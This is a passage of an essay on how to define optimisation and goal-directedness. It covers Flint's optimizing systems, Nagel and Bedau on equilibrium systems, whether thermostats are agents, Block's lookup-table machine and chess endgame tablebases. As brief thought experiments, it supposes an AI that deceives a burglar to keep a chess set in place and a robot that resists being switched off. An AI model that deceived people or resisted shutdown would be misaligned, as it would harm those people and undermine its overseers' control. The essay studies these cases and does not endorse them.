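In 2020, Alex Flint proposed a definition based on how a whole physical system behaves, including whatever does the optimising and whatever it works on, rather than on what changes when a part is removed. His *optimizing system* tends to evolve towards one of a set of *target configurations* from anywhere in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*, and continues towards the same target set when perturbed.

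His first example was a program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with a guess, x, and adjusts it to reduce (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² is exactly 2. At each step it calculates the slope of that function, 4x(x² − 2), and subtracts a thousandth of the slope from the guess. From a guess of 1 the slope is −4, so the next guess is 1.004, and the guesses rise towards 1.41421. If someone pauses the program halfway and changes the guess to 3, the slope there is 84, so the next guess is 2.916, and the guesses fall back towards 1.41421. Flint observed that this is unusual, since overwriting a variable in the middle of most programs makes them crash or give a wrong answer.

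Flint wrote that the first guess could be any number, which isn't quite true of the program he published. Starting from −1, the program settles on −1.41421, whose square is also 2. Starting from 0, it stops at once because the slope is zero, and starting from 30, each step overshoots further than the last. This doesn't undermine his definition, since he held that every basin has an edge beyond which the system no longer heads for its original target.

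A team of builders in a sealed chamber with materials, food and a blueprint is another optimizing system. If somebody knocks down a wall, the builders put it up again. Billiard balls bouncing around a table are not an optimizing system, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. A satellite is not one either, because a nudge puts it in a new orbit and it does not tend to return to the old one.

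Flint proposed three ways of comparing optimizing systems. One is *robustness*, which is how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb and how large they can be. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley recovers from a push, but a wall across the slope will stop it. If the valley also contains a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the robot can lift the ball over the wall. Flint considered the difference between the two systems a matter of degree.

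*Duality* is how far an observer can separate the part that does the optimising from the part being optimised. A robot moving a vase is highly dualistic. It may still succeed if someone shifts the vase, but cutting one of its wires can stop it. A tree is not dualistic, because no separate part of it grows the rest.

A system has *retargetability* if a microscopic change could give it a new target and leave it just as robust. Altering a few memory cells could make the robot carry the vase to another room, or push the ball to the top of the hill. No change that small would make an ordinary ball settle halfway up the slope. The square-root program is easy to retarget, since changing the 2 in its code to a 3 makes it converge on 1.732 instead.

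### Flint on the cap and the liver

Flint tested his own definition against Filan's counterexamples. He excluded the bottle cap because the target set, in which all the water is inside the bottle, is no smaller than the basin. The water stays where it was, as the parts of a rock stay together. He also argued that the system isn't robust, because a water molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in. He said this was the same point put another way. If stray molecules did return, the basin would be larger than the target.

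*Draft: Introduction to optimization* reaches the same conclusion by measuring optimisation in bits. It subtracts the starting state's score from the final state's score. In the 20-metre valley, a ball that starts 5 metres from the lowest point begins with 1 bit, because half of the valley is at least as good as its starting position. It ends with 6.6 bits, a gain of 5.6. Water that starts and ends inside the bottle gains 0 bits.

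For Flint, a person trying to earn money, taken together with the economy around her, is an optimizing system, because she can overcome many obstacles on the way to a higher bank balance. Her liver is necessary for this, but in his view there is no general answer to whether the liver is the part doing the optimising. He compares this to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting, or whether a car's fuel pump moves the car.

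This avoids saying that the liver wants money, but it doesn't give Filan much of what he asked for. He wanted to know whether one component, a trained controller, was optimising something, and learning that the controller and its surroundings together form an optimizing system does little to answer that. Flint's own example of a robot and a vase shows that some systems can be divided into parts clearly enough for the question to make sense.

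The Go game shows the same gap. Filan thought that Flint's definition gives the right answer there, perhaps only against a weaker opponent, because the game tends towards a win for his side from many positions. However, it would do so even if he weren't trying, because Shin would step in. The definition correctly classes the room as an optimizing system aimed at a win, but to conclude that Filan himself is aiming at one, someone has to separate him from the rest of the room.

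### Hot bars and extra dimensions

A ball rolling into a valley satisfies Flint's definition of optimization, and he accepted this, since he never said that every optimizing system has a goal. *Draft: Introduction to optimization* also counts things rolling into craters as optimization, on the grounds that optimization is a weaker notion than agency and easier to understand first. Flint's definition can therefore include the ball and still work for optimization, but it would need a further condition to exclude the ball before it could define goal-directedness.

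Even as an account of optimisation, it has trouble with a metal bar that is hot at one end. Heat spreads along the bar until the temperature is even, whatever the starting pattern, as long as the metal doesn't vaporise. If someone reheats the end, the temperature evens out again. The reader who suggested this example worried that nearly any physical system would then count as optimising for disorder.

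Flint's essay contained a possible answer in a passage about the universe. The universe is running down towards a uniform state, but Flint counted it as at best an extremely weak optimizing system because almost every possible arrangement of its matter is already close to uniform, which makes the target hardly smaller than the basin. The same is true of the bar if one counts all the ways its atoms could be moving. But if one counts patterns of temperature along the bar, an even temperature is one pattern among a vast number, so the bar easily passes as an optimizing system.

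Counting every arrangement of atoms would also exclude far too much. Another reader pointed out that a closed physical system never ends up in a smaller set of arrangements than it started in, because entropy, which measures the size of that set, doesn't fall. The ball stops at the bottom of the valley only because friction turns its motion into heat, and the warmer valley has more possible arrangements than before. A mushroom growing in a sealed box also increases the number of possible arrangements, although it looks as much like an optimizing system as a tree does.

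Yudkowsky had already dealt with this in 2008. He imagined a switch that decides whether the world is saved or destroyed, and an operation that forces it into the right position. Physics requires the operation to get rid of one bit of entropy, perhaps by sending a photon of waste heat into space. People don't care about the photon, so disorder has gone down relative to what they do care about. For the ball, this means tracking its position and ignoring the heat in the ground. Flint's definition also requires a choice of which variables to track, but doesn't specify how to make it.

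The choice can change the result without limit. One reader imagined describing a system with extra dummy variables that reset to zero after every step. Ten binary variables make the basin 1,024 times larger but leave the target set the same size. In Yudkowsky's units, that adds ten bits of optimisation, although the system hasn't become any better at anything. The reader suggested requiring the simplest description, but expected observers to still disagree about which description that was.

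### Agents that keep things as they are

Flint excluded the bottle cap by requiring the basin to be larger than the target. A reader objected that this also excludes some systems that obviously have goals. Suppose a chess set starts in a certain position, and a very capable AI's only goal is to keep it there for as long as possible. The AI might hire guards, reinforce the building and deceive a burglar, but once anyone disturbs the set, it stops caring and won't put the pieces back. Because the AI never returns the set to the target position, the target and the basin are the same, as they are for the cap.

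One of Filan's readers imagined a superintelligent bottle cap, dedicated to staying on its bottle and equipped with manufacturing arms, that no human could remove. Under Flint's definition, this cap is part of an optimizing system if it would climb back on after someone pulled it off, but is treated like an ordinary cap if it would only prevent people from pulling it off. It is hard to believe that its classification should depend on what it would do after a removal that never happens.

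Dropping the requirement of a larger basin would make the definition include the superintelligent cap and the AI with the chess set, but also the ordinary cap and the rock. The reader who invented the superintelligent cap suggested that it differs from an ordinary one because it would stay on in a much wider range of circumstances, including some in which clever people were trying to remove it. Someone then asked how to count circumstances, since a boulder outlasts a human being in many of them. The objection shows that a simple count won't work, but it doesn't apply to another difference between the caps. The ordinary cap resists every threat by being rigid, while the superintelligent cap responds differently to different threats.

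Other readers wanted to replace the target set with a ranking of configurations from worse to better. Someone who wants to travel as fast as possible has no target speed, so a ranking describes her better. Flint's own example of a person earning money has no upper limit either. But with rankings, Shah's construction for the twitching robot works again, because an observer can always choose a ranking that puts whatever the system did at the top.

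The last objection concerns optimisation that happens in one go. To find the lowest point of x² − 6x + 10, a program can follow the slope downhill, as the square-root program does. It can also use algebra, since the slope is 2x − 6, which is zero when x = 3. The algebraic method seems to be optimisation, but it has no series of improving guesses, and overwriting an intermediate result would make the answer wrong. A defender of Flint's definition replied that the computer as a whole still passes through a series of states and ends with 3 in its memory, whatever was stored there before. That is true, but the same is true of a program that writes 3 into memory without using any function.

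### Pendulums and bowls

Philosophers of biology had discussed the rolling ball example decades earlier. In 1943 the mathematician Norbert Wiener and two colleagues tried to explain purpose in terms of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, and others followed them in looking for a purely physical account. In one of the best-known accounts, the philosopher Ernest Nagel held that goal-directed behaviour has *plasticity*, meaning that the system can reach its goal by different routes and from different starting points, and *persistence*, meaning that it adjusts when something would otherwise stop it from getting there.

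His standard example was the water content of human blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. When someone drinks water, the kidneys remove more water from the blood and the muscles release less into it. When the person sweats, the opposite happens.

A marble in a bowl also has both properties, since it reaches the bottom from any side and returns there after a push. A pendulum coming to rest has them too. Mark Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, called the task of excluding such cases the equilibrium problem. *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* makes a related comparison between the search for stability results in mechanics and arguments about persistence in biology. Nagel himself conceded that without a further condition the term would apply to "well nigh all processes" and distinguish nothing.

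Bedau rejected the idea that something has a goal only if people take an interest in where it ends up, because there are probably living things that nobody will ever discover, and they still have goals. Taking an interest in where a marble ends up also doesn't give the marble a goal.

Nagel's solution was to require independent variables, each of which can take any value within limits, whatever the values of the others. The marble is supposed to fail this requirement because its height up the side of the bowl determines the force pulling it back. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha 2022) called the requirement somewhat obscure. Bedau complained that Nagel hadn't made clear which variables he meant, and tried the possibilities one at a time.

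If a goal-directed system needs only two independent variables, a pendulum hung from a rubber band whose length changes with temperature qualifies. If it needs two independent forces that restore it to its goal, a steel pendulum with a magnet underneath qualifies, because gravity and the magnet both pull it back. Neither seems more goal-directed than a plain pendulum. Requiring the restoring forces to coordinate excludes the magnetic pendulum, but also the kidneys and muscles, which respond separately to the blood. Requiring the disturbing forces to be independent of the restoring ones excludes almost everything, because a system keeps to its goal by matching each disturbance with a correction.

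Nagel had replied to an earlier critic by allowing that match if the system itself brings it about. His example was the Watt governor, whose two weighted arms spin with a steam engine and spread outwards as the engine speeds up, cutting off some of the steam. If someone disconnects the governor, the engine can run fast or slowly with the arms at any angle. The balance between the engine's speed and the arms' angle therefore comes from how the machine was put together and not from a law of nature.

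Bedau answered that the same is true of the marble. If the bowl shatters, nothing brings the marble back to where the bottom used to be. A bowl's shape is as much a matter of construction as a steam engine's linkage, so it is hard to see how Nagel's condition could admit the engine and exclude the marble. Bedau also doubted that more complexity would help. He described a pendulum hanging from another pendulum in a gravity-free chamber, with a waterfall powering its magnet and the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge controlling the length of its rubber band, and observed that it still had no goal.

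Bedau's method of adding parts to a pendulum also produces a counterexample to Flint's retargetability. Retargetability might seem to offer what Nagel was looking for, because a tiny change can give a robot a new target but can't do the same for a marble. However, if the steel pendulum has an electromagnet on either side and a single memory cell controls which one is on, changing that cell moves the pendulum's resting place from left to right. The pendulum returns to the new place as reliably as it did to the old one, so it is highly retargetable even though it is still a pendulum.

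Bedau concluded that equilibrium systems lack a goal when their behaviour is of no value to anything. If a marble in a bowl were a creature's organ of balance, it would be part of a goal-directed system because the creature would benefit, even though the marble would move exactly as before. This account gives the right answer for an ordinary marble in a bowl, but it requires a goal to be good for somebody. A man who ruins his health trying to count the blades of grass on his lawn seems to have a goal even if his counting benefits no one.

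The marble is not the only reason Okasha thinks that attempts to define goal-directedness by outward behaviour have failed. Such definitions also make it hard to identify which of several end states is the goal, and to explain how a system can pursue a goal it can't reach. A salmon swimming home to the stream where it hatched is goal-directed even if the stream has dried up and there is no target configuration for it to reach. Okasha suggests looking instead for an internal state that represents the goal and helps produce the behaviour, which the salmon may well have and a marble in a bowl does not. Filan likewise wanted a definition that refers to how a system works.

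## Thermostats: the simplest system that might have a goal

Unlike a marble in a bowl, a thermostat has a part that arguably represents a goal. A sensor measures the room's temperature, a dial holds the set point, and a switch turns the heating on or off according to the difference between them. With the dial at 20 degrees, the switch might turn the heating on below 19 and off above 21. If somebody turns the dial to 22, the room settles around 22.

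Some people say that a thermostat is trying to keep the room warm because it detects and corrects errors, as a person would when trying to hold something steady. Others are unconvinced because one rule describes everything the thermostat does, and anyone who knows the rule can predict each time it will switch on or off without asking what it is for.

The founders of cybernetics would have sided with the first group. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) called behaviour teleological when negative feedback controls it, meaning that the gap between an object's present state and its goal determines what the object does. Their example of a machine with a purpose of its own was a target-seeking torpedo. People build clocks for a purpose, but they denied that a clock has a purpose of its own, because it isn't moving towards any final state. They didn't mention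 thermostats, but a thermostat fits their definition with one qualification. They counted behaviour as purposeful only if the object supplies the energy for it, and a thermostat controls energy that the boiler supplies, so on their terms the purposeful machine is the thermostat and the boiler together.

### Dennett's thermostat

Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) uses the thermostat as one of its simplest examples, after people, clams and a chess computer. Dennett describes it as turning off the boiler as soon as it comes to believe that the room has reached the desired temperature. For him, a system is a believer only if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour "reliably and voluminously". A thermostat easily meets the requirement of reliability but barely meets that of volume, because it can do only two things.

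The thermostat's belief and desire are also hardly about temperature. If an engineer connected the same device to a speed sensor and a throttle, it would regulate an engine's speed without any internal changes. Dennett argued that such substitutions become harder as a device gains more ways of sensing and acting. Suppose a heating controller also monitors whether anyone is at home, which windows are open and what fuel costs, and can close the blinds or order more oil. That controller would not work if it were connected to an engine, because its internal states fit houses and little else.

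Dennett thought that the fit between a rich device and its environment works in both directions. Such a device, if frozen in one state, works properly only in a very specific environment. If it can change state, its sensors detect a move to a new environment and push it into a state that suits the new conditions. An ordinary thermostat has almost none of this specificity or adaptability, so it has a goal only in a minimal sense. Dennett's argument suggests that systems can have goals to different degrees.

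This seems to conflict with Flint's view, since he considered it a feature of some optimizing systems that a tiny change could give them a new target. But turning the dial from 20 to 22 only changes the temperature the thermostat aims for, while moving the box to an engine changes what it regulates. People can easily adopt new targets too, but moving a person to a railway wouldn't turn her beliefs about heating into beliefs about trains.

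The philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposed a stricter rule, the unity condition, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many different stimuli. No single chemical or physiological explanation covers all of these episodes and nothing else, but in each one the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. A thermostat seems to fail this test because the same simple mechanism closes the switch every time. That mechanism already unites the thermostat's behaviour, so saying that it wants the room to be warm adds no further unity.

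### Agents and devices on a grid

Orseau and colleagues used a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons to test their method for calculating whether a system is an agent or a device. They moved a yellow triangle along various paths and scored each path twice, once as the work of a device and once as that of an agent.

A device in this experiment chooses its next move from two facts: what is directly in front of it and which way it last moved. There are six kinds of cell and four directions, which makes 24 combinations. With four possible moves for each, there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, fixed rules that a device might follow. The calculation doesn't check them one at a time. It keeps a count for each combination, and gives a move the probability

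(times the device has made this move in this situation + 1) / (times it has been in this situation + 4)

The first time the triangle meets a wall while heading north, each move has a probability of ¼. If it then turns west three times in a row, the probability that it will turn west again rises to 4/7, so repetitive behaviour quickly becomes easy to predict.

An agent wants to reach one of four balloons, and the program gives each balloon a starting weight of ¼. For each goal, the program works out the best moves from every square. It allows for mistakes by averaging over all possible error rates. If the agent makes ten moves, taking the only best move each time, the path has a probability of 1/11 under that goal. If the agent instead chose at random among four moves each time, the same path would have a probability of about one in a million.

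The likelihood of the whole path under each kind of description is the product of the probabilities of all the moves, and the odds are the ratio of the two likelihoods. Orseau and colleagues report each likelihood as a negative natural logarithm, so a lower score means a better prediction. A difference of 1 between the scores changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7. The odds below are calculated from their scores.

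| Path | Device score | Agent score | Favoured description |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device, by over 250 million to 1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent, by about 940 to 1 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent, by about 98,000 to 1 |
| Along the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device, by at least 30 million to 1 |
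| Towards one balloon, then another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent, by about 700 trillion to 1 |
| At random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, by about 12 to 1 |

The clumsy route to the blue balloon still counts as an agent's, because the balloon is hard to reach and a device would probably miss it. For the path that changes direction halfway, Orseau and colleagues used a version of the calculation that lets an agent occasionally switch goals. Without goal switching, the agent score is 92.14 and the triangle looks like a device.

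On the random path, both descriptions predict worse than chance. Guessing uniformly among four moves for 100 steps would score 138.6, which is better than either. The calculation still has to rank one of them higher because it considers only agents and devices.

The wall-following path is the most like a thermostat, and its result is the least satisfactory. The published figures are inconsistent, since the two scores differ by 25.46 while the paper's own comparison gives 17.24, though either figure is overwhelming evidence for a device. A bigger problem is that the calculation included only the balloons as possible goals. Orseau and colleagues admit that an observer might be tempted to say the triangle wants to avoid walls. Including that goal would probably have made the agent score much better. The device description might still have scored higher, because the triangle turns the same way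 at every wall, and an agent that merely wanted to avoid walls could turn either way.

### Why the thermostat is on the boundary

Orseau and colleagues placed the thermostat "on the knife edge" between devices and agents, though they didn't run the calculation for it. It can be described as a device ("if the temperature is below the set point, start heating") or as an agent ("keep the temperature close to the set point"), and the two descriptions are about equally simple. The mechanical description is clearly better for a falling stone, while the goal of a program that plays Go well is far easier to state than its mechanism.

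Suppose that in some programming language the device description takes 40 bits and the agent description takes 42. If each extra bit halves a description's weight, the odds are 4 to 1 that the thermostat is a device. In another language the lengths might be 43 and 41, and the odds would be 4 to 1 that it is an agent. On the grid, a longer path usually settles such a question, because one description keeps predicting better than the other. But a year of records from the thermostat would not change the odds, because both descriptions predict the same clicks.

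The agent description is also short partly because it leaves out the fact that the heating warms the room. That fact is needed to get from "keep the temperature close to the set point" to "switch on the heating now". Counting it in the description's length would favour classifying the thermostat as a device.

The two descriptions would imply different behavior if the heater stopped warming the room. A device that follows the rule would keep switching the heater on when the room was cold, while an agent that wanted a warm room and could learn what the heater did would stop.

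### Rewiring the heater

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way.

They illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it slips the opposite way 25 per cent of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, while choosing left gives it 0.3. So far, a mouse that wants cheese behaves like a clockwork mouse that always turns right.

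To tell them apart, an experimenter changes either the ice or the usual position of the cheese. If the cheese is now on the right with probability only 0.1, choosing left gives the mouse a 0.7 chance of getting it. Choosing left is also better if the cheese's usual position is unchanged but the ice makes the mouse slip three times out of four. The experimenter keeps the new arrangement for many trials so that the mouse can learn about it, then checks whether the mouse has switched to the left, as one that wants cheese would.

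Kenton and colleagues represent this in a causal graph with two layers. The lower layer contains the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. The upper layer contains the rule, or *mechanism*, that determines each of these: how the mouse chooses, how slippery the ice is and where the cheese tends to be. If changing the ice or cheese mechanism changes how the mouse chooses, the graph has an arrow from that mechanism to the mouse's. Their algorithm uses such arrows to work out which variables are an agent's decisions and which are the outcomes it cares about, so the analyst doesn't have to know either in advance.

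They give two reasons for preferring this approach to that of Orseau and colleagues. First, when a system has only a few possible behaviours, such as a single choice between on and off, any policy is already so short that describing it in terms of a goal could not make it shorter. The thermostat is close to this case. Second, the earlier method uses only what a system actually does, so it might classify a rock as an agent because the rock happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock is a weak example, because "it stays put" is at least as short as any goal that would explain its behaviour. The objection is stronger for the thermostat, whose everyday behaviour fits both descriptions equally well.

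If an electrician rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on at 18 degrees. As the room falls to 17 and then 16, the thermostat will leave the heater on because the temperature is still below 19. Its sensor registers the fall, but nothing in the thermostat uses that evidence to revise the rule. A person who wanted a warm room and saw it getting colder would turn the heater off. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that an existing thermostat is not an agent.

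Kenton and colleagues do count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, because this larger system adapts. If the designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would probably have made a different thermostat, perhaps one that switches on above 21 degrees and off below 19. Kenton and colleagues treat learned policies that stop changing after training the same way. They accept that having to consider a system's origins may seem inconvenient, but regard it as an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

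### What the designers add

The two verdicts are compatible because they concern different systems, and an investigator could check each of them. The appeal to the designers explains why the box switches at temperatures that people find comfortable. It also lets us predict that if a manufacturer starts selling units that can both heat and cool, its next thermostats will follow a different rule, which nobody could learn by examining a single thermostat.

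But the same reasoning works for bottle caps. If bottles had wider necks, manufacturers would make wider caps, so a cap together with its manufacturer also adapts. A rock together with the plumber who chose it to block a pipe adapts in the same way. In all these examples the people do the adapting, and we already knew that people have goals. Including the designers therefore can't explain why a thermostat seems a better candidate for having a goal than a bottle cap.

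Appealing to a thermostat's designers seems to help predict its behavior only if they are still at work. If a company monitors its thermostats and sends them new software every week, it might respond to a rewired heater with a new rule within days. Someone who wants to know what the thermostat will do next winter should therefore treat the box and the company as one system. If the company went bankrupt ten years ago, its designers would once have adapted the thermostat to such a change but can't now. Calling that thermostat part of an agent describes its history but doesn't help predict how it will respond to the next change.

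The negative verdict on the installed thermostat depends on what counts as a decision. Suppose a house needs 20 kilowatt-hours of heat a day. A 4-kilowatt heater will run for five hours. If someone replaces it with a 2-kilowatt heater, the thermostat will run it for ten. The action now has a weaker effect on the world, and the thermostat has compensated. If the decision is the position of the switch at each moment, the rule stayed the same and only the temperatures changed. But if the decision is the number of hours of heating per day, it went from five to ten in the same weather, which looks like adaptation.

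The rewired heater still gives a clear result on either description. When the response is measured in daily hours, the thermostat runs the cooler all day, which is the wrong direction. It can cope with a change in how strongly the heater works, but not with a change from heating to cooling. It is therefore adaptive over a narrow range, which a yes-or-no definition can't express.

An engineer could program a thermostat to run the heater for ten minutes and reverse its rule if the room has become colder. This thermostat would pass the test with no help from its designers, although it might contain only a few more lines of code than one that fails. It is odd that so small a difference should decide whether something is an agent, but the difference does seem relevant, because only the self-testing thermostat responds to the heater's effect on the temperature.

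### Recent exclusions

Several recent writers have denied that thermostats are agents for reasons that don't involve rewired heaters. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, require an agent to build a model of the world, use it to evaluate the consequences of alternative actions, and be able to choose the best one reliably. To meet these conditions, a thermostat would have to copy its model of the room, run one copy with the heating on and another with it off, and compare the results. An ordinary thermostat acts on the current reading without deliberating. This makes it a *simple reflex agent*, the least sophisticated of five kinds in a standard classification by Russell and Norvig that Adlam and colleagues describe.

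Adlam and colleagues chose their definition of agency to study whether a purely quantum system could deliberate as people do, given that quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state. Their exclusion of thermostats follows from that definition. They don't claim it is the only correct one, so the exclusion isn't an argument against using "agency" more broadly.

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026) argue that thermostats should not count as agents. They say that a thermostat "merely reacts", because it has no internal dynamics that would let it evaluate alternative possibilities or act on them. They also appeal to intuition, since they think most people would not want to call it a true agent. They try to make the distinction measurable by dividing systems into three classes. Class I systems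 have no memory and pass their input on without any qualitative change. Class II systems have memory but transform their input by a fixed rule. In Class III systems, the rule itself changes in response to the system's past outputs. They propose that belonging to Class III is necessary for agency but not sufficient.

The thermostat doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. Kagan and colleagues put classical on/off thermostats in Class I, but list "Bang Bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on or fully off, as an example of Class II. In Class I, by definition, an observer can recover the input from the output, apart from noise. But an observer who knows only that the heating is on can't tell whether the room is at 12 degrees or 17. A thermostat that switches at 19 and 21 also has a kind of memory, because at 20 degrees the heating may be on or off depending on which threshold the temperature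 crossed last. Kagan and colleagues treat such dependence on history as a sign of memory.

Their simulation also doesn't settle which of the lower classes a thermostat belongs to. Its switch turns on and off in a regular cycle regardless of the input, so it behaves more like a timer than a thermostat. But even if a thermostat belonged to Class II, Kagan and colleagues would still deny that it could be an agent, because its rule would be fixed. The self-testing thermostat is harder for them to exclude, since its own past effects change its rule.

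*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) sets a higher minimum, which a thermostat doesn't meet because it neither appraises the significance of a situation nor revises its commitments. Ferreira writes about AI assistants that accompany someone all day and must judge when to interrupt, wait or stay silent, which requires working out what matters at the moment and why. A sensor reading that crosses a threshold can set off a response, but Ferreira doesn't count a fixed trigger as a judgement. A thermostat set to 18 degrees turns on the heating when the temperature drops below that, whether the house is full of guests or has been empty for a month.

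Ferreira nevertheless credits Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow with showing how a machine can be goal-directed, by sensing a gap between its current state and a target and acting to reduce it. But he thinks feedback doesn't explain how a target comes to matter. His position therefore allows that a thermostat has a goal but isn't an agent. The other exclusions may allow this too, since they also set conditions for agency, which a thermostat could fail while still being directed at a temperature.

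A system can also deliberate without adapting, or the reverse. A thermostat with a fixed model of the room could simulate the next hour with the heating on and off and choose the option with the better result. If somebody rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, this thermostat would keep turning it on when the room was cold, because its model would still predict warming. The self-testing thermostat would correct itself within minutes without comparing possible futures. It is hard to say which is more goal-directed, although both seem more so than an ordinary thermostat.

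## Lookup tables: the right behaviour without any reasoning

Rewiring the heater distinguishes two thermostats because they respond to the change differently. If two systems would respond in the same way to every possible change, no behavioural experiment could distinguish them, even if they worked differently inside.

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes such a pair. One is a person taking a Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine for, say, an hour and tries to tell which is which. The other is a machine that stores every sensible conversation of that length on tape.

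To build the machine, a team of programmers lists every string of sentences that somebody could type in an hour. They keep the strings that read as conversations in which the second speaker always makes sense. They might choose these by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine keeps only the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types its fourth sentence.

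The machine can reply sensibly to anything the judge might say, so it counts as intelligent under any definition based only on what a system would say. Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it. He allowed that Martians who thought by quite different methods from ours could be intelligent, and claimed only that looking up the answer doesn't count.

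Block extended the machine from conversation to action, which makes it a test case for goals. An intelligent creature could have eyes that work like a digital camera. It could then receive only finitely many sequences of pictures in a given time, so programmers could in principle list an action for each sequence. A robot with such a table might walk to the freezer whenever a person who wanted ice cream would, go to the shop if the freezer was empty, and turn away from a cone filled with axle grease. If the robot nevertheless wants nothing, then knowing everything a system would do isn't enough to establish that it has a goal.

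It is easier to deny that the robot is intelligent than to deny that it has a goal. Dennett, who ascribed desires to anything the intentional stance predicts well, could say that this robot wants ice cream. Someone who needs a definition to judge what a machine will do loses nothing by agreeing with him. If a person in the robot's place would resist being switched off, the robot will resist too. The inner workings of a real machine give evidence about how it will behave in untested situations, but the robot's inner workings can't add anything, because Block has stipulated its behaviour in every situation.

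### Whether the table could exist

An obvious objection is that nobody could build Block's machine. He arbitrarily supposed that English has 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. A tree that stores only one reply to each remark is smaller, because only the judge's fifty sentences can vary, but it still has about 10⁷⁵⁰ branches. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ particles, which is fewer than the number of possible six-sentence conversations.

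Block replied that his machine only has to be logically possible, because his opponents were offering an account of what intelligence is. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber defended the Turing test against Block in *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015). Shieber argued that no memorising machine could pass the test in our universe, because it could only store conversations too short to be a real test.

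Both can be right. An impossible machine is a fair counterexample to a claim about what "goal" means. But someone who wants to classify machines that engineers might build can ignore a table larger than the universe, and can infer from an hour of sensible conversation that the speaker isn't reading from one. This inference treats behaviour as evidence of what is going on inside, which is a weaker claim than saying that nothing inside matters.

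In 1978, Dennett responded to an early version of Block's paper by proposing an amendment under which a system would count as intelligent if it could respond sensibly without a search that grows exponentially with the length of the task. Block answered that this concedes his point, because it puts a condition on the system's inner processing. He also thought the condition would draw the line in the wrong place. If a system only has to postpone exponential growth for long enough, a cleverly compressed table might pass a short test. If it has to avoid exponential growth altogether, people might fail, since human brains may also use methods that would become unmanageable on longer tasks.

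### Who did the thinking

Others would say that the intelligence is real but belongs to whoever compiled the table. Block agreed that if his machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers must have thought of it. He compared the machine to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, and who seems brilliant to anyone who doesn't know the method. But Block denied that every machine's intelligence belongs to its designers, because a machine that could learn and solve problems would find answers that none of them had thought of.

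The programmers can't be the whole explanation, though. Block added in a footnote that a machine with the same tapes would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it, even though there would then be no one else to credit with its puns. In his view, the machine is unintelligent because its processing is so elementary. The accidental version is also a problem for the claim that the robot's desire for ice cream is really its programmers' desire, because a robot produced by accident would have no programmers and would still go to the freezer just as reliably.

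### The endgame tablebase

Chess provides a real counterpart to Block's imaginary table. An *endgame tablebase* stores the result of perfect play for every position with up to a given number of pieces, counting kings and pawns. The largest complete set covers up to seven pieces. According to revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, it holds 423,836,835,667,331 positions in 18.4 terabytes, or about 0.35 bits per position.

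*Op1*, an article that the free chess server Lichess published in February 2026, describes a partial table for eight pieces. The table takes up 63 tebibytes and covers 1.3 per cent of legal eight-piece positions. In every position it covers, at least one white pawn and one black pawn block each other's way forward, as they do in about half of the eight-piece endings in real games. Full eight-piece tables are "not on the horizon".

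The longest forced checkmate with seven pieces takes 549 moves. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) reported that the physicist Marc Bourzutschky examined the eight-piece endings without pawns and found one in which the winner needs 584 moves to reach a simpler won ending. By that measure, the record for seven pieces is 517.

A program builds the table backwards from the end of the game:

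1. It lists every position with a given set of pieces and either side to move, and marks each checkmate as lost for the player to move.
2. It marks a position as won if the player to move can reach a lost one.
3. It marks a position as lost if every legal move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until a round marks nothing new. Whatever is left is a draw.

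Suppose White has a king on b6 and a queen on h7, and Black has only a king on a8. If it is Black's turn, the king must move to b8, and the queen then gives checkmate on b7. Once the program has marked the position with the black king on b8 as won for White, it can mark the original position as lost for Black.

Captures and promotions change which pieces are on the board, so the program needs the smaller tables first. For a full set of eight-piece tables, it would then have to solve the endings without pawns, then those with one pawn, and so on up to six. The partial table avoids much of this work because two pawns that block each other can't promote until one side makes a capture.

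Once the table is built, perfect play requires only retrieval. It took about thirty years to establish that, in the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov, Black's only way to draw was to move a bishop into the corner. The table gives that answer instantly. The program that built the table found the move by checking every possibility. No programmer thought of it, whereas somebody had to think of each pun in Block's machine.

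### When stalemate wins

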